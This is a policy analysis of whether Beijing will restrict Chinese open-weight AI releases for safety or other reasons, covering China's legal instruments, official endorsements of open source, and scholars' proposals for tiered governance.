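# Would Beijing restrict open-weight AI releases for safety reasons?

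## What open weights are and how China could restrict them

Several Chinese companies publish AI models close to the world's best as files that anyone can download and run. They include Alibaba, which releases many of its Qwen models this way, and the startups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The leading US developers mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked first in blind tests on a web-page coding leaderboard, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed companies to release such a capable model openly.

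On 17 July, a day after that release, China's leader Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source, and he also called for AI that stays secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a tension between these two aims that the government has not yet resolved. Whether the government will stop such releases, and whether safety would be the reason, depends partly on what a release consists of and which officials have legal authority over it.

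### Weights, hosted access and open source

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that applies them to whatever the user types. Training sets these numbers and requires a great deal of computing power. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has a copy of them has, for practical purposes, the model.

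A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Many companies do both, and some publish one model while holding back another. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of the models that scientists use, therefore classifies individual releases as open or proprietary where possible and marks many model families as mixed.

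Publishing a model's weights does not make it fully open source, because an outsider would need the training data and training code to rebuild it from scratch. Developers rarely publish both. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models, like Meta's and Mistral's, would not count as open source under a strict definition that required the training data. Chinese officials and companies nonetheless say "open source" when they mean published weights. The missing data matters little to the question of restriction, since a user needs only the weights to run a model or change its behaviour.

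A model's size partly limits who can use it once it is downloaded. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes some Chinese models small enough to run on a phone and others, such as Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, that require powerful computers. According to Webster, the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. That would stop a hobbyist but is unlikely to stop a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

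### Why a release cannot be undone

With hosted access, the developer can use software to screen questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. The developer can also log what an account does, close the account, or replace the model overnight if someone finds a dangerous flaw. A person who downloads the weights runs the model without the developer's controls, and the developer does not learn what they use it for.

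Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard remains in the weights when they are released. But users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as cheap and easy, and cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to a harmless task. Licence terms do not make up for this weakness. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

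Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button". The developer can delete the download page, but copies remain on other people's machines, and those people can share them. A government that wants to keep a model's weights out of circulation therefore has to act before they are published. Afterwards it can do little more than punish the company and forbid the next release.

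Private delivery is a middle course between publication and hosted access, in which the developer gives the file to chosen customers under contract. This matters in China because parts of the state want their own copies of the weights. The Jamestown Foundation points out that government, financial and military users can run such models offline on classified data, and no foreign provider can cut them off. A ban on publication need not end this, since a Chinese developer could still give them the file directly.

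### The bodies with a say

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides whether a chatbot may be offered to the public in China. It runs the security assessments, keeps the register of approved services, and led the writing of the 2023 rules on generative AI. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports. It issues the export catalogue, which lists technologies that may not leave China or may leave only with permission, jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology, which provides the technical judgement.

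Two other bodies have less direct influence. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, shapes where investment goes and takes part in security reviews of foreign investment. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates telecoms operators and sets industrial policy for software and electronics, so the cloud companies that host models depend on its goodwill. Both bodies and the science ministry co-signed the 2023 rules.

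The commerce ministry has recently been the most active of the five. According to the newsletter Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, it has led closed-door talks since June 2026 on limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. The planning commission, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models in China, and officials had decided nothing when the newsletter was published. The commerce ministry's lead is only weak evidence that officials are worried about foreign access rather than danger, because the ministry also holds the legal instrument best suited to stopping a transfer abroad for any reason.

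### The first legal route: rules on public services

Before October 2026 Chinese law offered two main ways to get at a model release, and neither had published weights in view.

The first is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that provide generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. The research firm China Policy counted 748 services filed by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Regulators may inspect a provider, require it to explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend a service that breaks the rules.

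The drafting history suggests that uploading a file of weights does not count as providing a service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* found it unclear whether the April 2023 draft would cover an open-source model that was simply ready to download and install. The final version is narrower. According to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the public, directly or indirectly, but the final text dropped the word "develops" and kept only direct provision. It also excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

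Özcan and colleagues write that the measures apply to open and closed models alike. This is true of services, since a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has the same duties whether or not its model can be downloaded. But it does not mean that publishing the weights is itself regulated. As the measures are worded, a developer could post a model on a foreign download site without filing anything. The duty to file would arise only when someone built a public service on that model in China, and it would fall on whoever provided the service.

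The rules still give the regulator some indirect control over open models. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, written while the EU was still debating its AI Act, reported technical requirements that barred companies from building public services on another firm's unregistered model, though they could use one for research. This gave developers good reason to register their models if they wanted Chinese businesses to adopt them. In a later case described by the legal site Just Security, a Chinese court also focused on those who deploy models, reasoning that a neutral technology supplier can become a contributor to infringement by modifying a model and commercialising it.

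A broader law could close the gap. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) still listed it as not enacted.

### The second legal route: technology export

The export regime looks outward. It sorts technologies into three classes, and the export catalogue lists the first two:

| Class | What the exporter must do |
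|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nothing makes the export lawful |
| Restricted | Obtain a licence before the technology leaves China |
| Free (everything not listed) | Register the contract with the commerce authorities |

The general regulations set a two-step procedure for restricted technologies. The exporter must get preliminary approval before negotiating in earnest with the foreign party, and then submit the signed contract to obtain the licence. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that exporters of solar technology also need the licence for foreign-exchange, banking, tax and customs formalities. An automatic licence is a milder form of the same requirement, which officials grant on application without reviewing the individual case.

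The grounds for listing a technology are broad. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives them as national security, the public interest, public morality, human health and safety, the environment, and the requirements of other laws or treaties. The same grounds apply to both prohibited and restricted technologies, so the text alone does not show which class a given technology belongs in.

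The catalogue had no entries for large language models before the draft revision of October 2026 proposed adding some of them. Until then they fell by default into the free class, so exporters did not have to ask permission in advance. The export procedure also suits published weights poorly, because it assumes a contract and a known recipient abroad, and a free download has neither. An official who wanted to stop a release could still argue that it moved technology from China to foreigners, which is the test the ministry's spokesperson gave for whether a transaction is an export.

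### Pressure without a rule

Gaps in the law protect Chinese developers less than they would protect companies elsewhere. Webster assumes that the government can stop a company from releasing weights "through legal or other means", and concludes that officials did not consider the releases up to Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Meinhardt and colleagues mention two examples of what those other means might be: reported travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives, and the campaign against technology platforms that began in late 2020. Every large developer also needs the Cyberspace Administration's approval for its own chatbot, so it would have reason to comply with a quiet request to delay a release.

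Informal pressure from officials leaves little trace. If a Chinese company publishes one model and withholds the next, outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials told it to or it made a business decision. A single withheld model is therefore poor evidence of a ban, and officials may still be pressuring developers even if no ban has been published.

### Four motives, often in one rule

A government or company might hold back weights for safety, meaning to prevent harm from misuse or from loss of human control over AI. It might instead want to keep valuable technology from rivals, or to control speech, since a model on a private computer runs without the filters and logs that Chinese services must maintain. It might also want revenue, since customers who can download a model don't have to pay its developer for access. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*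 cites a judgement from the newsletter ChinaTalk that some Chinese labs will be unable to afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

Officials could support the same restriction for different reasons. If Beijing required a licence to publish any model that is good at finding security holes in software, the rule would serve safety by keeping a hacking tool from criminals. It would also deny the tool to American intelligence agencies, and the licensing review would let officials test how the model answers political questions. Foreign customers who had planned to download the model would have to pay for hosted access instead.

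The details of such a rule would be better evidence of its motive than its preamble. Thresholds tied to dangerous abilities, testing before release, and limits on sharing the weights with Chinese customers as well would suggest a concern for safety. If any Chinese firm could have the weights and no foreign firm could, however careful, rivalry would be the better explanation. A rule meant to control speech would focus on what people inside China can access. A company protecting its revenue needs no rule, since it can decline to publish its weights.

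The existing catalogue already serves several purposes. Its prohibited list includes editing human germ cells, on the ground that it can do great harm, as well as rare-earth processing, where China has an industrial lead to protect, and making Xuan paper for calligraphy. Official language also makes the purposes hard to tell apart. Webster notes that safety and security are generally the same word in Mandarin, so a promise to keep AI "safe" may refer to preventing pandemics, foreign spying or protests. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report on the October draft in the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts speak of keeping core technologies from leaving the country, protecting China's economic interests and preventing harm to international peace.

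Forecasts of what Beijing will do differ mainly in which motive they expect to prevail and how strongly. They fall into four views:

- Beijing will keep weights open, because it gains more from the spread of Chinese models than it fears from their misuse.
- Beijing will let developers publish most models and will hold back only the most capable, once their abilities become dangerous enough.
- Beijing will restrict releases, but to deny technology to rivals and keep political control, with safety as a secondary reason or a justification.
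- Beijing will leave the decision to developers, and they will withhold their best weights for commercial reasons before the state has to act.

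## The view that Beijing will keep weights open

The simplest forecast is that China will keep allowing open-weight releases. Its leaders have repeatedly endorsed open-source AI in policy documents, and the state benefits from published models in ways it could not easily replace. Officials have also allowed the release of a series of increasingly capable models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes a full statement of the case by Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies China's AI governance. Loke sees openness as a long-term orientation. In her account, China's leaders think AI offers enough benefit for everyone and don't accept that a lead of a few months at the frontier decides much, which would mean that a country loses little by giving away its best model.

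### What China's leaders have endorsed

Beijing's endorsement of open source predates today's language models. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a national AI plan of 2017, whose drafters were thinking of open-source development in general. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, points to a single line encouraging open-source AI in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in 2023.

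Official support became more detailed after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. At that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, China presented proposals to other governments in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). A month later, the State Council issued instructions to Chinese ministries and provinces in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the "AI+" plan. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026 (English translation by Euclera). Xi (2026) then addressed the subject himself at the 2026 conference, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. All four texts support open source and also promise control.

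| Date and text | On open source | On control |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025, global action plan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | "build cross-border open-source communities" | "explore categorized and tiered management approaches" |
| 26 August 2025, "AI+" plan (State Council) | "Promote a thriving open-source ecosystem" | "categorized and graded management" |
| March 2026, five-year plan (Euclera) | "strengthen the open-source ecosystem" | "tiered management of technology applications" |
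| 17 July 2026, conference speech (Xi) | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" |

The State Council's "AI+" plan offers the most practical help. It orders rewards for open-source contributions and encourages universities to count them towards students' course credits and academics' records. The State Council also wants Chinese open-source projects to gain international influence. Local governments have backed the policy with money, and those of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have all invested millions in open-source AI, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. In March 2026 the central government's annual work report credited Chinese models with leading the global open-source ecosystem, as the economist Martin Chorzempa notes in DigiChina's *Technology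 in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

Xi put his own authority behind the policy in a speech on 17 July. In the first of four points, he said countries should "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". His second point was that they should "strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. On the same day, the planning commission and other departments issued an action plan whose measures include open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

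Journalists and analysts disagreed about how much the speech had settled. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) presented it as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open models. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, read it more cautiously. The text supports that reading, since it gave open source only one line, which restated the existing position. Sheehan would have expected more if the leadership were fully committed to the policy, because much of the speech was a pitch to developing countries and open models are China's best selling point with them. The word "openness" recurs in the speech, but Chinese officials often use it to refer to trade and investment.

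Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", and called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Sheehan tentatively read the saying as a hint that the plan could change if the technology did. The government's own summary, in the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the lines on open source and security but omits this passage. The omission is a small detail, but it doesn't suggest officials were preparing anyone for a change of course.

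### What the state gets from published models

Official praise for open weights carries more weight because the state has several things to gain from them. Most of these gains follow from a shortage of computing power. According to the Jamestown Foundation, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had five per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. The foundation took his remarks from a text posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the figures are his own estimates.

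American companies also invest far more in AI than Chinese ones. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI capital investment in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America put Chinese investment at $98 billion, which is still less than a third of the American figure. Luong lists xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the American and Chinese models with the most training compute in 2025. Grok 4 took about 33 times as many calculations to train as Qwen3-Max.

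Publishing weights eases this shortage. A lab with too few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving users of its current one, which Webster mentions as one reason Chinese startups release openly. Once the weights are public, users can run the model on their own machines or rent it from a cloud company, so the lab can keep more of its chips for training. Developers around the world also adapt the model to their own languages and tasks, and many publish the results.

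Chinese labs also build on each other's releases, so they don't each have to pay for the most expensive stage of training. DeepSeek, for example, used outputs of its R1 model to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen to reason, and claimed that the result could beat OpenAI's o1-mini. Luong argues that this cycle of release and improvement has helped Chinese labs stay close to the frontier with far less hardware.

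The argument is stronger for running and adapting models than for training new frontier models. A company in Brazil that fine-tunes Qwen may find a useful technique, but its work doesn't give Alibaba more chips. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

Chinese chipmakers also benefit from open weights. Part of Nvidia's strength is CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips, and a competitor has to make popular models run well without it. With a model's weights, Huawei's engineers can run it on their own chips, find the slow calculations and rewrite the software for them without waiting for the model's developer. Liang told investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's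 and factories could not make enough of them. One goal of the five-year plan is closer coordination between models, chips, cloud services and applications, which is easier when chipmakers can download the models.

So far, Chinese chips seem to have gained more from running open models than from training them. At the July 2026 conference, Paul Triolo, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues, saw Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren and other firms exhibiting large groups of linked chips. These were typically labelled as tested or ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba or MiniMax. Zhipu had also trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's chips. But Alvin Wang Graylin heard from practitioners that frontier training still depended largely on recent Nvidia-class hardware, which Chinese labs use through partners abroad.

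Beijing might also keep weights open because the state itself needs secure systems. In a June 2026 article summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei compare the ways a ministry or bank could get access to a capable model. If it uses a foreign company's hosted model, its data leaves the country, Chinese officials cannot inspect the system, and the company can cut off the service. A Chinese company's hosted model deals with the first two problems, but the user still depends on a supplier. Only running a copy of the weights offline removes that dependence, and it also lets ministries, banks and the military fine-tune the model on classified data. Gu Lingyun, a scholar who spoke at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

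American law also makes publication more attractive. The US government can block exports of advanced chips to China, but as of August 2026 it had no legal means of controlling published weights. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Chinese legal scholars have noticed that Chinese models can therefore spread with little restriction through Hugging Face, the main download site for open models. This may change, since by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing banning open models based on their country of origin.

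Officials have to weigh these gains against the danger that someone will use a published model against China. A senior engineer at Zhipu told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's security, and the United States, which does have it, already has stronger models. Zhipu publishes weights, so the engineer has an interest in saying this. The argument also depends on models staying expensive to run and American models staying ahead, and Chinese developers are working hard to change both.

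### The crackdown that has not come

Webster, writing in August 2026, points out that Chinese companies have kept releasing open models, including DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, even though observers have been predicting since January 2025 that Beijing would force them to close their models. Luong, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counts 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025.

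Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to restrict open weights out of fear that dissidents will use uncensored models, although some of these predictions assumed it would have that fear. Anyone in China who wants to reach large numbers of people online must pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the police could probably trace any attempt to mobilise the public, with or without AI. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights before release, and few dissidents could afford the hardware that the most capable models need. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead Beijing to impose controls, but as of August they evidently had not.

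Officials may also worry less than outsiders expect about the dangers that Western safety researchers emphasise. People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid comparatively little attention to the use of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If this is right, the government had little safety reason to stop a release in the summer of 2026. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought that officials' attitudes were beginning to change.

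Webster does not conclude that China has committed to open weights. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and the 2023 rules on generative AI require the state to give the two equal emphasis. This formula doesn't settle what officials should do when a model is both valuable and dangerous. Webster writes that the government "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance" in such cases.

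The many failed predictions are evidence against the idea that Beijing is eager to close models and waiting for an excuse. They are weaker evidence about how it will treat the next model, because officials were judging less capable ones. In DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang uses the term "trigger-based regulation" for an approach that the plan endorses, in which the authorities let a technology develop with few restrictions and intervene quickly once concrete risks appear. Zhang says they have taken a similar stance towards generative AI, and that this approach caused sudden swings in earlier technology policy. Outsiders would therefore see no gradual tightening before a restriction.

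Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin at the July conference that the government was not pushing them to close their weights, and they described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business matter. DeepSeek, which according to Graylin and colleagues is now partly state-owned, intends to keep publishing its weights. If the state had already decided against open weights, it would be odd for it to exempt a company it partly owns.

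These accounts are hard to reconcile with press reports from the same month that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Graylin suggests that the labs might not know what officials are planning, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the limits might be narrower than a general move to closed weights. The first explanation is hard to believe for Alibaba and Zhipu, since both reportedly took part in the talks. The third fits the evidence better, because a lab leader could truthfully report no pressure to close existing models while officials discussed what to do about future ones. Executives speaking to foreign visitors at a state-backed conference also had good reason not to mention any dispute with regulators. Their accounts make a general order to close weights in July 2026 unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about future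 models.

### How far the endorsement commits Beijing

A government can support open source and still forbid the publication of a particular model. In the passages on open source, Chinese officials promise to encourage communities, platforms and projects, but not to let developers publish whatever they build. The 2025 global action plan calls for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", which leaves the government free to decide later what is sensitive. The promises of tiered or graded management would also give officials a basis for treating the most powerful models differently.

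The policy also does not require companies to publish their weights. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves labs such as Alibaba free to become more closed. If the plan allows a company to keep its best model private for profit, it presumably also allows the state to keep one private for security. In October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed adding some large language models to the export catalogue, which nothing in Xi's July speech rules out.

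The practical reasons for openness are also only a partial obstacle to restriction. Developers could deliver weights privately to ministries, banks, the armed forces, and chipmakers such as Huawei without giving foreigners access. This would be less convenient than a public download, especially for small firms and local governments left off the list of recipients, but it would keep most of the domestic benefit. But help from developers abroad depends on foreigners having the weights, as does the influence China hopes to gain in developing countries, where access to its models is part of the appeal of the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

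People who expect openness to last can reply that these foreign benefits depend on China publishing good models. Developers abroad build on Qwen or Kimi because they are cheap and close to the frontier, and many would lose interest if China released only its second-best work. Webster says that American companies keep even their older models closed while China "apparently shares its best with everyone". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says China has a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries depend on its technology, since there are no cheap, open American alternatives. Beijing would give up part of that chance if it held back the country's best models.

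Xi's endorsement could also matter inside the bureaucracy. Sheehan notes that people across the Chinese system use the leader's words to win regulatory fights and research grants. A company or ministry that opposed a restriction could now cite Xi's line on open source, though supporters of the restriction could cite his line on security.

The reply is persuasive against a broad ban but less so against a narrow one. Alibaba already sells one flagship model, Qwen3-Max, only through its API. Qwen still had the largest family of adapted models on Hugging Face by the end of 2025, so developers abroad evidently did not abandon it because its best version was closed. They may be more likely to leave if a rival offers a better model to download, but while the leading American companies keep their models closed, the models China does release could still be the best available for download.

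The analysts who expect Beijing to keep weights open also allow for such exceptions. Schaefer thinks China is not ready to abandon open source, but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Loke argues that a blanket ban is unlikely because regulators since 2023 have preferred narrow prohibitions that don't discourage innovation. But Loke also expects them to prohibit "unchecked capabilities" and keep exploring risk tiers, and calls whether future Chinese AI takes the form of open weights "almost beside the point". On this account, Beijing would keep sharing AI technology with the world even if it blocked the release of one unusually dangerous model.

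## The view that only the most capable models will be held back

Several Chinese legal scholars want to turn exceptions of this kind into a system, usually called tiered governance. Developers could publish ordinary models with little or no formality and stronger ones after a review, but could not publish the most sensitive ones. Officials would have to sort models before release because nobody can recall published weights, and China would keep most of the benefits of openness only if officials blocked few models.

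### The scholars' proposals

The most detailed scheme comes from Chen Bing of Nankai University, who presented it at the May 2026 roundtable of the Supreme People's Court. The court's intellectual property division had convened the meeting. As the Jamestown Foundation summarises the proposal, Chen would sort open-source technology into three tiers:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file with a regulator.
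- Developers of strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and have to pass a security assessment.
- Developers of core technology that bears on national security would in principle not open it at all, or would open it only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

Chinese law requires a filing for a public service built on a model. Even Chen's lowest tier would add to this by also requiring a filing for the model's release.

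The middle tier would need new export procedures for releases with no named buyer, and officials would have to judge the model assuming that anyone might get it. The top tier's "strictly controlled scope" could still include the ministries, banks and military users that want their own copies.

Chen's categories describe how much a technology matters to the state, not how dangerous it is. A model could count as strategic because it helps people break into computer networks, or because it gives Chinese industry a lead that officials want to keep. Export controls also do not restrict users inside China, so a criminal in Shenzhen could still get a model that is withheld from a hospital in Nairobi. A government could therefore adopt Chen's scheme mainly to compete with other countries.

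Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a test much closer to a safety rule. In a 2026 article in a science-policy journal, Huang calls for a negative list, which would set out what the law forbids and allow everything else. The list would bar developers from publishing a model's weights if someone could use them to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. These criteria would apply equally to commercially worthless models and world-leading ones.

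The Jamestown Foundation names three more prominent experts who favour some form of tiered and classified regulation: Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law. Zhou published an article on the legal governance of open-source models in 2024, before DeepSeek's success and before any Chinese model had come close to the frontier. Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin published one in 2025 on legal safeguards for "responsible innovation" in open-source AI.

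Zhang Huibin is also one of the strongest advocates of openness. In *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights*, Zhang and Xu Lei treat publishing model weights as a strategic choice for China, for reasons such as sovereignty and the shortage of computing power. They also expect countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the accompanying technical standards and governance norms. They call this "using technology to carry rules".

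Zhang and Xu propose new law alongside investment in infrastructure and in the developer communities that maintain open projects. Their stated aim is to make open weights a widely available infrastructure while China keeps control of the technology. Anyone who shares that aim has good reason to support tiered rules that restrict only the most capable models. A serious accident involving a Chinese open model could discredit open releases altogether, and blocking a few models in advance might protect the rest.

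Scholars outside law have reached similar conclusions. *Ethical Governance Challenges of Open Source Models for Disruptive Technologies*, which covers AI and synthetic biology, recommends grading risks dynamically. That would suit open models, because an alarming capability may become commonplace within a year, and a fixed list would soon restrict models that gave criminals no new abilities.

### How official these ideas are

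None of these proposals is law, and they differ a good deal in how close they are to the government.

| Text | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Li's negative list | 2026 | Scholarship, from a project with major state research funding |
| Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei's article | June 2026 | Scholarship |
| Model Law on Artificial Intelligence | 2023 | Experts' suggestions for a future law |
| Chen Bing's three tiers | May 2026 | One scholar's proposal at a discussion hosted by a court |
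| Yuyuan Tantian's explanation | July 2026 | State-media commentary |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Official guidance without binding force |

Developers don't have to follow the model law, whatever it provides on open source. It is the easiest of these to mistake for official policy, because its title and layout resemble those of a bill. Zhou Hui led the group that drafted it, and according to the Jamestown Foundation, it came from independent research at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Neither the State Council nor the standing committee of China's legislature asked for it, and its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions".

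The court roundtable needs to be interpreted with similar caution, because judges on an intellectual property court decide disputes over patents and software and don't write export rules or security assessments. By hosting the discussion, the court showed that scholars may openly propose restricting open-source AI, even though China's leader has praised open-source AI. The court did not endorse Chen's answer.

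By late July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining to a general audience the reasoning for a tiered approach, in which only the most capable models would be held back. State media would be unlikely to do this if the leadership had already ruled the idea out, and officials sometimes prepare the public for a decision before making it. But a commentary account cannot commit a ministry to a policy. The explanation also came ten days after Xi called for encouraging open source, so it could have been meant to reassure people that openness had limits.

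### What official guidance tells developers

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is the document most likely to represent official thinking. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released it in September 2025 with the national computer emergency response centre. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration. Contributors came from laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

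The drafters name two such risks. One is that a flaw in a published model spreads to every product built on it. With Qwen alone, this could affect more than 100,000 adapted models. The other is deliberate misuse, since open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The drafters separately warn that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

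The drafters' remedies are much milder than Chen's or Huang's. For open models, they ask only for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from a base model, a recommendation Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Such an assessment does not address a criminal who retrains a model that has no flaws. For weapons, the drafters want developers to exclude sensitive material from the training data. A developer could follow both recommendations and still publish the weights.

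Framework 2.0 introduces a system for grading risk, which regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt. It grades a system on how intelligent it is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. These factors work reasonably well for a medical chatbot, since the company that runs it knows its purpose and can count its users. But a developer that uploads weights doesn't know who will download them or why. Two of the three factors would be guesses, and officials would have to grade the release almost entirely on capability.

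Guidance of this kind can become binding fairly quickly in China. TC260 issued a draft plan for standards within four months of the framework's first version, and rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless judged that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk, and observed that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules until then.

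A new version came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. TC260 again prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more urgent about the dangers that a tiered system would address. It says that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger and more intelligent, which is changing the balance between attackers and defenders. It also says that models have begun to improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether the technology will develop beyond their ability to predict and control it.

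The new framework has an appendix on the principles for grading risk, so official guidance still includes the idea of tiers. But its opening principles still make promoting AI innovation "the first priority" (in translation), with preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance. An official could quote that sentence to support either releasing a model or blocking it.

### Why outside analysts expect this outcome

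Sunny Cheung and Shijie Wang make the fullest case that Beijing will adopt tiers, in an August 2026 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation. They argue that Chinese leaders treat development and sovereignty as parts of national security. Because open weights serve both, officials have security reasons to keep most models open and to hold back the few that could do serious harm. Tiers would let officials do both without contradicting Xi.

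Cheung and Wang write in their summary that Beijing "is converging on" tiered governance, but in their conclusion they call it a conversation among legal scholars and in the Party's media that seems to be gaining support. The more cautious conclusion fits their evidence better. Their strongest evidence of government interest is the commerce ministry's closed-door meetings with developers, where officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. That idea has more to do with keeping secrets than with preventing misuse, so the meetings are better evidence for some kind of tiers than for tiers based on safety.

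Other analysts base their predictions on what the models can do. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security holes on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, expects that as open-weight models approach the same cyber and biological risks, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, especially in open form (quoted in Shen, South China Morning Post, July 2026).

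The comparison is useful but imperfect. Anthropic, a private company, decided to restrict Mythos before the US government tried to control access, an attempt Webster describes as somewhat confused. Anthropic also kept the weights, so it could open access in steps, first to trusted defenders and then to the public with a less capable version. A Chinese developer could do the same only if it did not publish the full model, at least at first. That would be a large change for a startup such as Moonshot, whose reputation comes from open releases.

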